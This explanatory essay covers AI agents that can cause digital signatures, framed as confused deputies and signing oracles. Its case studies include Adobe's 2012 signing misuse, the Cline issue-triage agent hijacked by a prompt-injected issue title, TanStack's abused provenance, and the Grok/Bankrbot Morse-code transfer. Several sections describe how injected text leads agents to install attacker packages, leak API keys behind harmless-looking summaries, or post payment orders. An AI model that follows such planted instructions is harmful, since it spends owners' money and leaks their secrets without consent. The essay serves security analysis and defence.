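# AI agents that hold signing keys: confused deputies and signing oracles

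## What a digital signature proves and how a program can be tricked into signing

A digital signature is data attached to a message that lets anyone check that a particular secret key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the message since. Software companies sign their releases, developers sign changes to code, and cryptocurrency networks move money based on signed orders. People who rely on these signatures usually assume that a person, or a fixed program that a person wrote, decided what to sign.

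AI agents weaken that assumption. An agent is a program in which a large language model reads text, chooses actions and carries them out with tools, such as ones that search the web, edit files or send email. Some agents now have a signing tool. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) describes agents that sign Git commits (recorded changes to a code base), certify documents and vouch for software releases on behalf of their operators. These agents also read emails and web pages written by strangers, and that text can steer them. If a stranger's email leads an agent to sign a payment, the signature is valid even though the key's owner never wanted the payment. Two older bodies of work explain how this can happen: the mathematical definition of a secure signature, and a problem that operating-system designers ran into decades ago.

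### Keys, signatures and authentication codes

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed digital signatures in 1976. Each user generates a matching pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other, the signing key, secret. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, described the parts of such a scheme in the form cryptographers still use. A key-generation algorithm outputs the key pair. A signing algorithm uses the signing key to produce a signature for a message. A verification algorithm takes the message, the signature and the public key, and returns true or false.

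In RSA, the best-known early signature scheme, the public key is a large number n with an exponent e, and the signing key is a second exponent d that reverses the effect of e. The signature on a message m is s = m^d mod n. Anyone can verify it by computing s^e mod n and checking whether the result is m. Real systems first use a hash function to reduce the message to a short fingerprint, and sign that. Working out d from n and e is infeasible if n is large enough, so the public can check signatures but cannot make them.

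Verifying a signature links a message to a key. Linking the key to a person usually requires a certificate from a trusted authority because, as Anderson and Needham point out in *Programming Satan's Computer*, an impostor can generate a key pair and list the public key in a directory under someone else's name. Showing that the person meant to sign the message is harder still, because the verification algorithm takes only the message, the signature and the public key, and none of these carries any information about how the message reached the signing key.

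A shared-key authentication code does a similar job with one key instead of two. The most common is HMAC, short for hash-based message authentication code. Sender and receiver both hold a secret key K. The sender computes a tag,

HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m)),

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256, opad and ipad are fixed constants, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit and ‖ joins them end to end. The receiver recomputes the tag and compares. A stranger without K cannot produce a matching tag, but the receiver can, and so the tag convinces the receiver and nobody else. If the two fall out, the sender can always reply that the receiver made it. A person who checks a digital signature holds only the public key and could not have made the signature. Non-repudiation, the claim that a signer cannot later credibly deny having signed, rests on that difference. Anderson and Needham,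 in *Robustness principles for public key protocols*, found the same gap in a key-exchange protocol in which one party, Alice, only ever decrypts and never signs. Her partner Bob learns that she is there, but he can prove nothing to an outsider, since he could have made up the whole exchange himself.

An agent that holds an HMAC key is as easy to trick as one that holds a signing key. But a misused signing key leaves its owner worse off in a dispute than a misused HMAC key does, because the resulting signature looks like proof to everyone.

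### The security definition and the message already signed

Before 1988 cryptographers often called a signature scheme "secure" without specifying the attack it was secure against. Goldwasser and colleagues sorted out the possibilities. They ranked what an enemy might achieve, from a total break (computing the signing key) down to an existential forgery, a valid signature on any new message at all, even a nonsensical one. They also ranked what the enemy might have to work with. The weakest enemy knows only the public key. The strongest can use the signer as an "oracle" and request signatures on messages of the enemy's own choosing, each request depending on the answers to earlier ones. Their scheme denies the strongest enemy even the smallest success, and that combination became the standard definition. In today's notation it takes the form of a game:

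1. A referee generates a key pair and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker submits messages to a signing oracle, one after another, and receives a valid signature on each. Q is the set of messages submitted.
3. The attacker outputs a message m* and a signature. The attacker wins if the signature verifies and m* is not in Q.

A scheme is secure if no efficient attacker wins with more than a negligible probability.

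Several early schemes failed at step 2. In RSA without hashing, the signature on a product is the product of the signatures, so an attacker who wants a signature on m can split it into two harmless-looking factors, have each signed, and multiply the results. In Michael Rabin's 1979 scheme, where a signature is a square root modulo n, an attacker can obtain even the signing key. The attacker picks a random x, asks for a signature on x² mod n, and receives some square root y. In half of all cases, the greatest common divisor of x + y and n is a prime factor of n, which reveals the key. Goldwasser and colleagues had in mind someone like a notary, who must sign more or less whatever clients bring. A secure scheme lets the notary do so without enabling clients to forge signatures on anything else.

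The condition in step 3 is necessary because an attacker could otherwise win by requesting a signature and handing it back. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that obtaining a valid signature from the real signer is no more forgery than passing around a genuine handwritten one.

When the signer is an agent, an attacker can plant an instruction in a web page that the agent reads. The agent then submits a payload, the exact content to be signed, that orders a transfer to the attacker's account, and the signing tool returns a signature. Because that payload went through the oracle, it is in Q, and the signature doesn't count as a win under the rules of the game. The scheme's security proof still holds even though the money has been stolen. A longer key or a better algorithm would not prevent this, because the definition assumes that the attacker has access to the oracle. The designer of the system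 around the key must decide who should have that access.

As long as the signing key stays secret, no one can produce a valid signature on a message that was never submitted for signing. A complete record of submitted payloads, stored where the agent cannot alter it, would therefore list every message the owner might have to answer for.

In 1995, the Cambridge computer scientists Ross Anderson and Roger Needham made this a practical rule. When signing or decrypting data, they warn, take care that you "never let yourself be used as an oracle by your opponent". One of their examples is a key-exchange scheme in which Alice and Bob each pick a random number, cube it modulo N and send the cube to a trusted server, which alone can extract cube roots. The server recovers both numbers, combines them with a bitwise exclusive-or and sends the result to Alice, who uses it to work out Bob's number, their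 shared secret key. Gustavus Simmons found an attack on this scheme. An eavesdropper, Charlie, intercepts Bob's cube, multiplies it by the cube of a number he has chosen, and submits the product as his own. An accomplice submits the cube of another number that Charlie knows. The server processes both submissions as usual, and Charlie removes the two known numbers from the result to get Bob's secret, without learning how to extract cube roots himself.

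The remedies in that paper are to label each kind of data explicitly and to use separate keys for separate purposes, so that an answer given in one setting has no meaning in another. These remedies work when the attacker's request is of the wrong type. They don't stop a payment submitted by a prompt-injected agent, because it is an ordinary payment, correctly labelled and signed with the key meant for payments.

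### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* recounts what he calls a nearly true episode at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The episode didn't involve cryptography. A compiler, the program that turns a programmer's text into something a machine can run, was stored in a directory named SYSX. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file called (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory. That directory also held the company's billing records, in a file called (SYSX)BILL.

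A user learned the file name (SYSX)BILL and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. When the compiler asked to open the file for writing, the operating system checked the compiler's license and allowed it. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

Hardy could not find a faulty line of code, and the code had been correct until somebody granted the compiler the license. The compiler could have rejected file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could have rejected names in SYSX, but the directory did not have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some users were entitled to write to it. A special check for (SYSX)BILL would have left every other sensitive file exposed.

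He concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources. Users lent it their permissions by running it, and the license gave it permission over SYSX. It was supposed to write statistics under the license and debugging output under the user's permissions, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which authority it was using. This confusion explains the term "confused deputy", which means a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it by someone without that authority. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program "switch hats" by explicitly choosing one authority. Some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and programs also needed permission for things other than files.

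Hardy preferred to solve this with capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and grant the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file and use it to write statistics. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the destination instead of typing its name. Someone with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to give, and so could not attempt the attack. The compiler would not need to check permissions, because the capability would already prove them.

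### Prompt injection and the agent with a signing tool

In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that a model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages. When the user asks the agent to summarize the inbox, the agent forwards the messages. The attacker does not need to know who the victims are, because the same email works on any inbox whose agent follows the instructions. Attackers have already targeted payments this way. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments.

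Hardy's story carries over to an agent that can request signatures:

| | Hardy's compiler | Agent with a signing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy | The compiler | The agent |
| Authority it uses | Its license to write in SYSX | Its access to the owner's signing key |
| Who chooses the content | The user who typed a file name | The author of the email or web page |
| Result | Debugging text over the billing records | A valid signature on the attacker's payload |

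An agent that an attacker can steer is also a signing oracle, a system that keeps its key secret but returns valid signatures on content someone else chooses. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes prompt injection as a way around authorization. It arranges the parties in layers, with the human user at the top and the tools at the bottom, and observes that injected text enters at the bottom layer but gains the authority of the top. For example, an agent needs permission to read an email inbox, which is full of text from people who have no permission to do anything.

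An important difference from Hardy's compiler is that a language model has no fixed boundary between data and instructions. The compiler always treated the file name as data and ran exactly as written, so the name changed only where the output went. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that the user's request and the fetched web page end up in one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), and that the model cannot reliably weigh instructions by where they came from. Injected text can therefore change what the agent tries to do. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference in terms of principals, the parties on whose behalf a program acts. It is unclear which principal the classic confused deputy is serving, whereas with an agent it is unclear what the principal intended.

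Capabilities helped the compiler because its code always specified which file was for statistics and which was for output. An agent could also hold separate capabilities for separate jobs, but the model would choose among them, and injected text can influence that choice. Narrow capabilities would still limit the damage, and wallet keys with built-in limits are a practical test of whether that is enough.

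*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent the older attack with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the typed text as a command. Language models have no equivalent protection, and the post calls them "inherently confusable" deputies, meaning that designers can reduce the risk but not remove it. It recommends ordinary, non-AI safeguards that limit what the system can do. It also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party.

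Applied strictly, the rule would take the signing tool away from any agent that has just opened a stranger's email. This is safe, but it rules out much of what people want such agents to do. For example, an agent that pays invoices has to read invoices written by other people.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, show that the same instruction to delete a file can be a legitimate task or an attack, depending on who issued it and what the user was trying to do, so inspecting the content alone is not enough to tell which it is. They define an action's context to include the user's request, the agent's steps so far and the sources it has reason to trust. An ordinary signature covers the payload but none of that context, so a payment order requested by the owner and an identical one requested by a web page verify the same way.

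### Repeated attempts

An attacker can usually try more than once. Suppose an agent signs an injected request with probability 0.2. It refuses a single attempt with probability 0.8, and ten independent attempts with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.107. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.893,

or about 89%. The starting figure is realistic for an unprotected agent: Sambrook and Sovio measured an attack success rate of 18.1% over 144 trials with three models that were prone to follow injections. A rate of 1% would give the attacker roughly a 10% chance over ten attempts and an even chance after 69.

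The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but test results show that this assumption can fail. In one coding test that Anthropic reports, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded in 9.26% of all attempts but never succeeded in nine of the scenarios. If every attempt had independently had a 9.26% chance of success, the chance of all 200 failing in a given scenario would have been about four in a billion. Some scenarios are evidently much harder to attack than others, and repeating an attempt on a hard one adds little to the chance of success. The formula then overstates the danger to a particular agent doing a particular job. It can also understate the danger, because a patient attacker learns from each refusal and improves the next attempt.

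The success rate for a single attempt also varies with the attack and the system around the model. Known attacks collected by the testing company Gray Swan succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1. A stronger automated attacker, trained on the same coding scenarios used in the test, succeeded 56.87% of the time, or 12.80% with an extra filter that looks for injected text. A safety classifier had diverted about 64% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every success without the filter came through that model. If an owner gives such a system a signing key, the key's safety depends on whichever model handles the request.

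### Stealing the key and getting the key used

An attacker who wants a valid signature can steal the signing key or get the agent to use it. Theft requires the key to be where the agent can read it, and Sambrook and Sovio note that agents' keys are commonly stored in plain files, environment variables or memory. Lan and colleagues hid a line in a web page's metadata that told the agent to confirm its connection by sending the user's API key, a password for software services, to an outside address. The user had only asked for a summary of the page. In most of 480 runs with a small open model, the agent sent out secret data, usually while replying with a harmless-looking summary. A signing key that the agent can read could be stolen the same way.

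An attacker can misuse a signing key without stealing it. Key isolation lets the agent request signatures but not read or copy the key, which prevents theft but not misuse. According to Sambrook and Sovio, the attacker must then persuade the agent to use the key, instead of reading it directly.

In the security game, someone who steals the signing key can sign messages outside Q, on any machine and at any time, without leaving a record on the owner's side. An attacker who misuses the key without stealing it can only add messages to Q, one request at a time, while the agent is running and within any limits the signing tool enforces. Theft is therefore generally worse, though the difference may be small for a wallet, because one signature can be enough to empty it.

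Recovery also differs between theft and misuse. After a theft, the owner has to revoke the key and persuade everyone who relies on it to stop accepting it, after which the thief's copy is useless. Replacing the key doesn't stop misuse, because the agent will request signatures with the new key as readily as it did with the old one.

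## Code signing at Adobe in 2012 and by AI coding agents in 2026

In July 2012, attackers obtained Adobe's signature on malicious files without stealing its key. Because this happened years before today's AI agents existed, the case is a useful baseline for judging what coding agents have changed.

### Malicious files with Adobe's signature

Adobe kept its code-signing keys in hardware security modules, devices that sign internally and do not release the key. Build servers, the machines that turn source code into finished programs, could send files to a signing service and receive signatures. Adobe believes that the attackers broke into a different machine first and moved from there to a build server. They then requested signatures "via the standard protocol used for valid Adobe software", according to a statement by Brad Arkin, who led product security at Adobe, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2012).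 The build server could only submit requests to the signing system, according to SecurityWeek's *Adobe Revoking Code Signing Certificate Used To Sign Malware*, but that was enough for the attackers to get their files signed.

According to Adobe's *Security Advisory* (2012), the service signed myGeeksmail.dll, a malicious add-on for web servers, on the evening of July 25. The next evening it signed, 27 seconds apart, the two files of pwdump7, a tool that extracts password hashes from Windows. Adobe found out when it received copies of the files. *Speaking of Code Signing* (Walton, 2012) quotes the September 27 announcement, in which Adobe says it shut down its signing infrastructure as soon as it had verified the signatures.

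When SecurityWeek asked whether anyone had stolen the certificates, an Adobe spokesperson answered, "Definitely not!" The investigation confirmed that the private key had never left the hardware. The signatures were not forgeries under the cryptographic definition either, because the real signer had signed all three files on request.

Adobe still had to treat the certificate as compromised. On October 4 it revoked the certificate for all code signed after July 10, about two weeks before the earliest known malicious signature. This covered any malicious files Adobe had not found, but also Adobe's own products signed in that period, so the company had to re-sign them and issue updates for its Windows software and for three applications that ran on both Windows and Mac. It waited a week after the announcement to revoke the certificate so that administrators of managed Windows networks could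 prepare. Administrators could not rely on moving the certificate to Windows' list of untrusted certificates, because that did not appear to stop the malicious tools from running.

The direct harm seems to have been small. Sean (2012) reported in *Adobe Cert Used to Sign Malware* that the security company F-Secure found none of the signed files among its customers. Adobe also reviewed every change to the source code that the build server could reach and found no tampering, according to CRN's *Adobe Signing Certificates Commandeered For Malicious Utilities*.

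A new key alone would not have stopped another intruder, so Adobe also changed its signing procedure. The old service had accepted requests based on the machine they came from. While Adobe worked on a permanent replacement, its interim service added "offline human verification" that each file was a genuine Adobe product.

### What the signatures on an agent's code cover

Code written by an agent can be signed several times before it reaches users, starting with the commit. Git, the software that records commits, lets anyone enter any name as the author. In an attack on the TanStack project in May 2026, for example, the attacker attributed a malicious commit to "claude", with an invented email address. Readers can check a commit signature, however. Hutchings (2019), announcing that GitHub would sign bots' commits by default, described signing as a way for a user or bot to vouch that they wrote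 the commit and that it is intact.

GitHub shows a "Verified" mark beside a commit whose signature it can check, but the signing key need not belong to the commit's author. According to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*, GitHub signs the commit with its own key when a person edits a file on the website. The mark then depends on the security of that person's account.

Since April 2026, GitHub's coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, has signed every commit it makes. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) presents the signature as assurance that the agent made the commit and that nobody has altered it. The agent can now also work in repositories that require signed commits, which previously blocked it. A team that relied on that requirement to ensure that a colleague took responsibility for each change now needs a separate rule, such as mandatory review.

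Copilot's commits list the agent as author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. They also link to a log of the agent's session, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). The log can supply some of the context that an ordinary signature leaves out, such as why the agent made a change. The commit signature covers the link, which is part of the commit message, but not the log itself. The co-author line names the person who started the task, who may never have read the result. If an agent instead signs with its operator's personal key, a verifier cannot tell the agent's commits from the operator's.

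Publishing a project's code as a package adds more signatures. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, signs each package it accepts. Many projects also attach a provenance attestation, a signed statement of where and how the package was built.

| Signature | What a verifier learns | What the verifier does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Commit signature | A particular key signed this exact change | Whether the key's owner read or wanted the change |
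| "Verified" mark | GitHub checked the signature and found it valid | What text an agent read before it wrote the code |
| Package signature | The registry accepted this exact file | Whether the uploader had the maintainers' permission |
| Provenance attestation | Which repository, workflow and build system produced the package | Whether the maintainers intended the code that ran during the build |

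### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool with several million installations. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers added an AI agent to sort issues, the bug reports and requests that users file on GitHub. Each new issue started an automated job, called a workflow, in which Anthropic's model Claude read the issue and could run commands on the machine running the job. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the workflow copied the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt.

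In *Clinejection* (2026), Adnan Khan, the security researcher who discovered the flaw, describes how a hostile title could get the model to install a package prepared by the attacker. Installing it would run the attacker's code. Claude complied in every test Khan ran on a copy of the repository.

According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the workflow itself had permission only to read the repository and write to issues. But it shared a cache, a store of files kept to speed up later jobs, with another workflow that published a test version of Cline every night. An attacker could plant altered files in the cache and wait for the nightly job to load them. The attacker's code would then run in a job that had access to Cline's publishing credentials.

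These were three tokens, one for npm and two for the marketplaces that distribute Cline's editor extension. Cline used them for nightly builds, but they also worked for official releases, because the marketplaces tie a token to a publisher rather than a single extension, and on npm Cline published both kinds of release under one package name. Cline told Khan that official releases required a maintainer's approval, but someone who held a token could skip that process by uploading directly.

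Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, and made it public on February 9 after several attempts to reach Cline. The company removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Staff checked their work on an npm management page that showed no active tokens. The next day an anonymous correspondent told Khan they held working Cline credentials. Khan passed on the warning, and Cline replied that it had revoked everything.

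At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used the surviving npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only change from the previous release was an added script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that Cline's users had not asked for. Cline's advisory, published as OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), reports about eight hours of exposure. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) counts roughly 4,000 downloads.

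How the publisher got the token is less certain than many retellings suggest. Khan found signs of a tampered cache in nightly jobs that failed between January 31 and February 3. He calls the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in but does not claim to have proved it. An independent investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concludes that another bug hunter came across Khan's test before he published it and used the same flaw to steal the credentials.

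Version 2.3.0 had no provenance attestation. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, compared its registry record with that of a nightly build from the same day. Both had signatures from the same npm key, but only the nightly build had provenance. According to Likhith, earlier releases had come from Cline's automated pipeline, but this one came from an ordinary user account. The monitoring system at Likhith's company, StepSecurity, detected the missing attestation and the change of publisher within 14 minutes.

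The missing attestation helped specialists who were looking for it, but it did not stop people from installing the package. Cline had set up trusted publishing, in which a workflow identifies itself to npm with a short-lived token, but as far as Plate could tell, Cline had not turned off publishing with older, long-lived tokens. Plate recommends that package managers let users block versions that lack the attestations earlier versions had.

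The attacker didn't need npm's signing key, because npm signs what an authenticated publisher uploads. The agent held neither a signing key nor the publishing token. If the attacker took the route Khan considers likely, the agent was a confused deputy that let the attacker into the build system, and the rest of the attack was ordinary credential theft.

### Malicious packages with valid provenance

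An attacker obtained valid provenance for malware on May 11, 2026. The target was TanStack, a widely used family of JavaScript libraries, and the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages within about six minutes. TanStack's own account, reposted as traeai's *Postmortem*, reconstructs the steps:

1. The attacker opened a pull request, a proposed change to the code. A workflow meant to measure the size of the change ran the attacker's code with access to the project's shared cache.
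2. The code left altered files in the cache, and the attacker closed the request.
3. Hours later a maintainer merged an unrelated change. This started the release workflow, which loaded the altered files.
4. The attacker's code searched the machine's memory for the short-lived token that identified the workflow, and used it to publish to npm directly.

The token also let the attacker obtain signatures from Sigstore, a public signing service. SLSA, the project that defines security levels for software builds, found in *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) that the attestations were cryptographically valid and correctly identified TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch. A user who compared them with the expected values would have found no discrepancy.

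In both the Adobe and TanStack attacks, the intruders controlled a build machine that was allowed to request signatures, and the signer checked where the request came from but not its content. Adobe's service trusted its build server. TanStack's maintainers found that once a project sets up trusted publishing, any code that runs in the workflow can obtain a publishing token, and nobody reviews individual releases.

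The TanStack attack was easier to notice than the Adobe attack but harder to undo. Outside researchers reported it after about 20 minutes, whereas Adobe announced its attack nine weeks after the first malicious signature. TanStack attributes part of this speed to luck, because the malware broke the project's tests and made both release jobs fail. Adobe could invalidate signatures from a chosen date, but TanStack's maintainers had to ask npm's staff to withdraw most of the bad versions, because npm does not let maintainers do this for packages that other packages depend on.

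Several reports said the TanStack attestations met SLSA's Build Level 3, but SLSA says npm's built-in provenance meets only Level 2, which requires a hosted build system that authenticates its provenance. Level 3 also requires that one build cannot tamper with another's cache and that code in a build cannot reach the signing credentials. A system that met those requirements would have blocked this attack. However, SLSA acknowledges that once an attacker's code is running inside a trusted workflow, no rule about the resulting attestation can repair the damage. Other checks might still catch the attack. An alert for packages published by failed jobs would have flagged TanStack's within minutes. Where builds are reproducible, an independent party could rebuild the package from source and see that the published version differed.

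Provenance can also contain evidence that nobody checks. On June 1, 2026, an attacker used a Red Hat maintainer's GitHub account to publish more than 30 malicious packages, again with valid provenance. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) explains that the attacker put a counterfeit release workflow on temporary branches (side copies of the code) that existed for as little as a second. The main branch was protected, but npm checked only the workflow's file name, not its branch. BoostSecurity inferred this configuration from the successful releases, without access to the settings.

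The attestations recorded the temporary branches accurately. A user who accepted only packages built from the main branch would have rejected the Red Hat packages but accepted TanStack's. BoostSecurity says the Red Hat attack would also have been stopped by npm's optional staged publishing, which holds a release until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. Adobe's human check in 2012 worked on the same principle.

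### Do agents add anything new?

There is a good case that they do not. The attacks on Adobe and TanStack exploited ordinary build systems. Khan observes that each technique in the Cline attack was already known. People fall for deceptive messages too. In March 2026, an attacker posing as a company tricked a maintainer of Axios, a package downloaded millions of times a day, into installing malware. According to Adventures in Nodeland, the attacker then took over the maintainer's logged-in browser sessions to publish a malicious version.

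A comment can also trigger a release without a language model. *openapi-react-query-codegen compromised through an exposed npm publishing workflow* (Sharma, 2026) describes an attack of August 28, 2026, on a tool that generates code for web services. When any participant in a pull request commented "npm publish", the tool's release workflow built and published that person's code. The attacker released ten malicious versions, which had valid provenance according to *Mini Shai-Hulud worm hits openapi-react-query-codegen, spreads across npm, RubyGems, and PyPI* (Kennedy, 2026). This workflow, like Cline's, was an oracle that a stranger could operate by typing, but it was more direct.

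But that workflow obeyed the comment because a programmer had written a rule telling it to. Corgea (2026) reports that the maintainer confirmed the workflow treated this exact phrase as authorization. The fix is simple, since the workflow can check who wrote the comment before acting on it. No one at Cline had written a rule that an issue title could install software. The model interpreted the title as an instruction to do so, and because an attacker could have worded the request in many other ways, Cline could not fix the problem by blocking a phrase. It removed the agent. Khan advised taking away the agent's ability to run commands and edit files.

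Agents can also reduce the effort an attacker needs. At Adobe, the attackers had to break into one machine, move to another and work out how to use an in-house system. Aitel (2012) remarked in *Code signing FTW!*, on the day of the announcement, that the attackers must have known the company well to find and use its custom signing interface. At Cline, a GitHub account and a well-worded issue title were enough to start the attack, though producing a release also required a malicious package, the shared cache and an overnight wait.

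The blogger astral100 argues that AI deputies are worse than older ones partly because their authority is unbounded. The Cline attack only weakly supports this, because the agent had few permissions and the attack depended on access to a cache, which the maintainers had not thought of as a permission.

An attacker could skip some of the extra steps if an agent signs its own work. Suppose text hidden in an issue leads Copilot to add a subtle security flaw to a program. Copilot would sign the commit and GitHub would mark it "Verified", without the attacker having to steal a token or tamper with a cache. A person might still have to approve the change before it was merged. If the reviewer missed the flaw, a Level 3 build system would still produce accurate provenance for the flawed package. SLSA's build levels cover whether the system faithfully turned the source code into a package, and leave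 it to other checks, such as code review, to catch malicious source code.

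## The Grok and Bankrbot transfer of May 2026

A signed cryptocurrency transfer takes effect almost at once and no bank can reverse it, whereas a signed code change usually waits for someone to merge it. On May 4, 2026, a stranger used a post on the social network X to move 3 billion tokens out of a wallet assigned to Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs there. During the attack, Grok wrote a message that a trading agent called Bankrbot treated as an order to pay.

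### How a chatbot came to have a wallet

Bankrbot is the X account of Bankr, a service that trades cryptocurrency on instructions in ordinary English. A user tags @bankrbot in a post and asks it to buy, send or launch a token. When someone first contacts the bot, Bankr automatically creates a wallet linked to that person's X account. Another company, Privy, runs the wallets on its servers. Privy's *From Terminal to Timeline* (2025) explains that users never handle a key and that Bankrbot can make transactions for them.

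Grok got its wallet in March 2025, when an X user asked it to name a new token. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and Bankrbot launched it. At the time, an account had to hold 5 million of Bankr's own tokens to launch a token. Grok's wallet did not have enough, so someone from Bankr's community sent it the tokens, according to The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025). DRB and 16 later tokens attracted heavy trading, and within a week Grok's wallet had received more than half a million dollars from the creator's share of the fees.

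The wallet first lost funds on the day DRB launched. *The Bankr $DRB Surge* (Peaster, 2025) reports that a user manipulated Grok into sending away trading fees worth about 4 ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Bankr then stopped responding to Grok. Its founder, known as Deployer or 0xDeployer, told The Block that Grok "was not built to responsibly manage its own wallet". But the wallet stayed open and kept collecting fees.

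### What happened on May 4

The attack seems to have begun with a membership token. Bankr had sold Bankr Club memberships as NFTs, which are unique blockchain tokens, and one of these reportedly let Bankrbot make a wider range of transfers for Grok's wallet. Accounts differ on how the token got into the wallet. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* says the attacker sent it, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) says the attacker reportedly did so. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* says only that the attacker had identified such a token in the wallet beforehand. Sending the token would have been a blockchain transaction, so the public record could show whether the attacker did it.

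It is also unclear how much the membership NFT mattered. According to a later copy of the company's manual, HivemindOS's *Bankr Documentation*, the original NFTs are commemorative and do not grant membership, which users now buy by subscription. If that rule already applied on May 4, the NFT could not have unlocked anything by making Grok a member.

If the gift worked, the attacker expanded the victim's authority before using it. The community member who sent Grok 5 million tokens in 2025 had done the same with friendlier intentions. Anyone who knows a wallet's address can send it tokens, so a stranger can grant a permission that depends on what the wallet holds.

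The attacker next posted a message in Morse code, reportedly with other odd formatting, and asked Grok to translate it. The attacker later deleted the post and CryptoSlate relied on other people's descriptions of it, so its exact wording is unknown, as is whether it used any tricks besides Morse code. Grok reportedly replied in public with the message in plain English, tagging @bankrbot and asking it to send the tokens.

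The evidence for the payment itself is stronger. Bankrbot posted on X that it had sent 3 billion DRB to an address beginning 0xe8e47, and the transfer appears on Base, the blockchain that DRB uses. According to BeInCrypto, the recipient quickly moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them, and the attacker's X profile disappeared within minutes.

Estimates of the tokens' value range from about $150,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto gives both "roughly $150,000" and a figure near $174,000 at the time of the transfer. The blockchain records the exact number of tokens, but their dollar value depends on the price used.

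0xDeployer said 80% of the funds had come back and Bankr would discuss the remaining 20%, some $30,000 to $40,000, with the DRB community. Some reports described the unreturned 20% as an informal bug bounty. A group called the DRB Task Force rejected that description and called the incident theft. It said the attacker offered to return the 80% only after community members had obtained the attacker's personal details. If so, the recovery depended on people identifying the attacker, and Bankr's system did nothing to ensure they could.

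### Which agent was the deputy

Bankrbot was the confused deputy in this transfer, because it had the authority to cause a signature and used it for someone who had no right to the money. Grok had no signing tool or key, although MEXC's *X user tricks Grok and Bankrbot into sending $200K using Morse code* (2026) describes both as AIs that controlled wallets. Grok translated a message and posted the result, which is ordinary work for a chatbot.

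Bankr describes the arrangement differently in its own statement, saying that whoever controls an X account controls its wallet, and that a prompt injection got Grok to issue the transfer instruction. On this view, Grok was a customer that had been tricked, and Bankrbot carried out its instruction. The weakness is treating control of an account as the same as control of what it posts. Grok replies to strangers in public, so anyone who could get it to repeat a sentence could send instructions to its wallet.

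Hardy's compiler confused two sources of authority. Bankrbot relied on only one, Grok's account, and identified it correctly. Its error was that it treated a post from the account as a decision by the wallet's owner. That owner is hard to identify, because xAI had not asked for the wallet and, according to 0xDeployer, nobody at the company administered it.

The sources are similarly unclear about who held the key. Bankr says that it "doesn't custody it or hold keys", while BeInCrypto says that Bankr signed and broadcast the transfer. Both statements can be true if Privy's servers signed the transfer at Bankrbot's request, which is how Privy describes its service. In its developer documentation, Base calls the Bankr wallet "self-custodied", which usually means that the owner holds the key.

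As at Adobe, the right to request a signature was enough, so the attacker did not need to know any of this, steal a key or find a flaw in the cryptography. Bankrbot submitted the payment through its normal channel, and the wallet's real key signed it. The Base network could confirm that the signature matched the wallet, but it could not detect that the order had started with a stranger's puzzle.

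### When one agent's output is another agent's order

A chain of two agents is harder to defend than either agent alone, because each can behave reasonably by its own standards. Morse code is a common way to get an instruction past a model's defenses, but here it could only have helped the attacker with Grok. Grok had translated the order into plain English before Bankrbot read it, so a filter checking Bankrbot's input for suspicious encoding would have found nothing.

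xAI could have checked Grok's replies for text that looks like a command, as CryptoSlate suggests. To do this well, it would need to know that tagging @bankrbot can spend money, and to know the same about every other bot on X that takes orders from posts. Any developer can launch such a bot without telling xAI.

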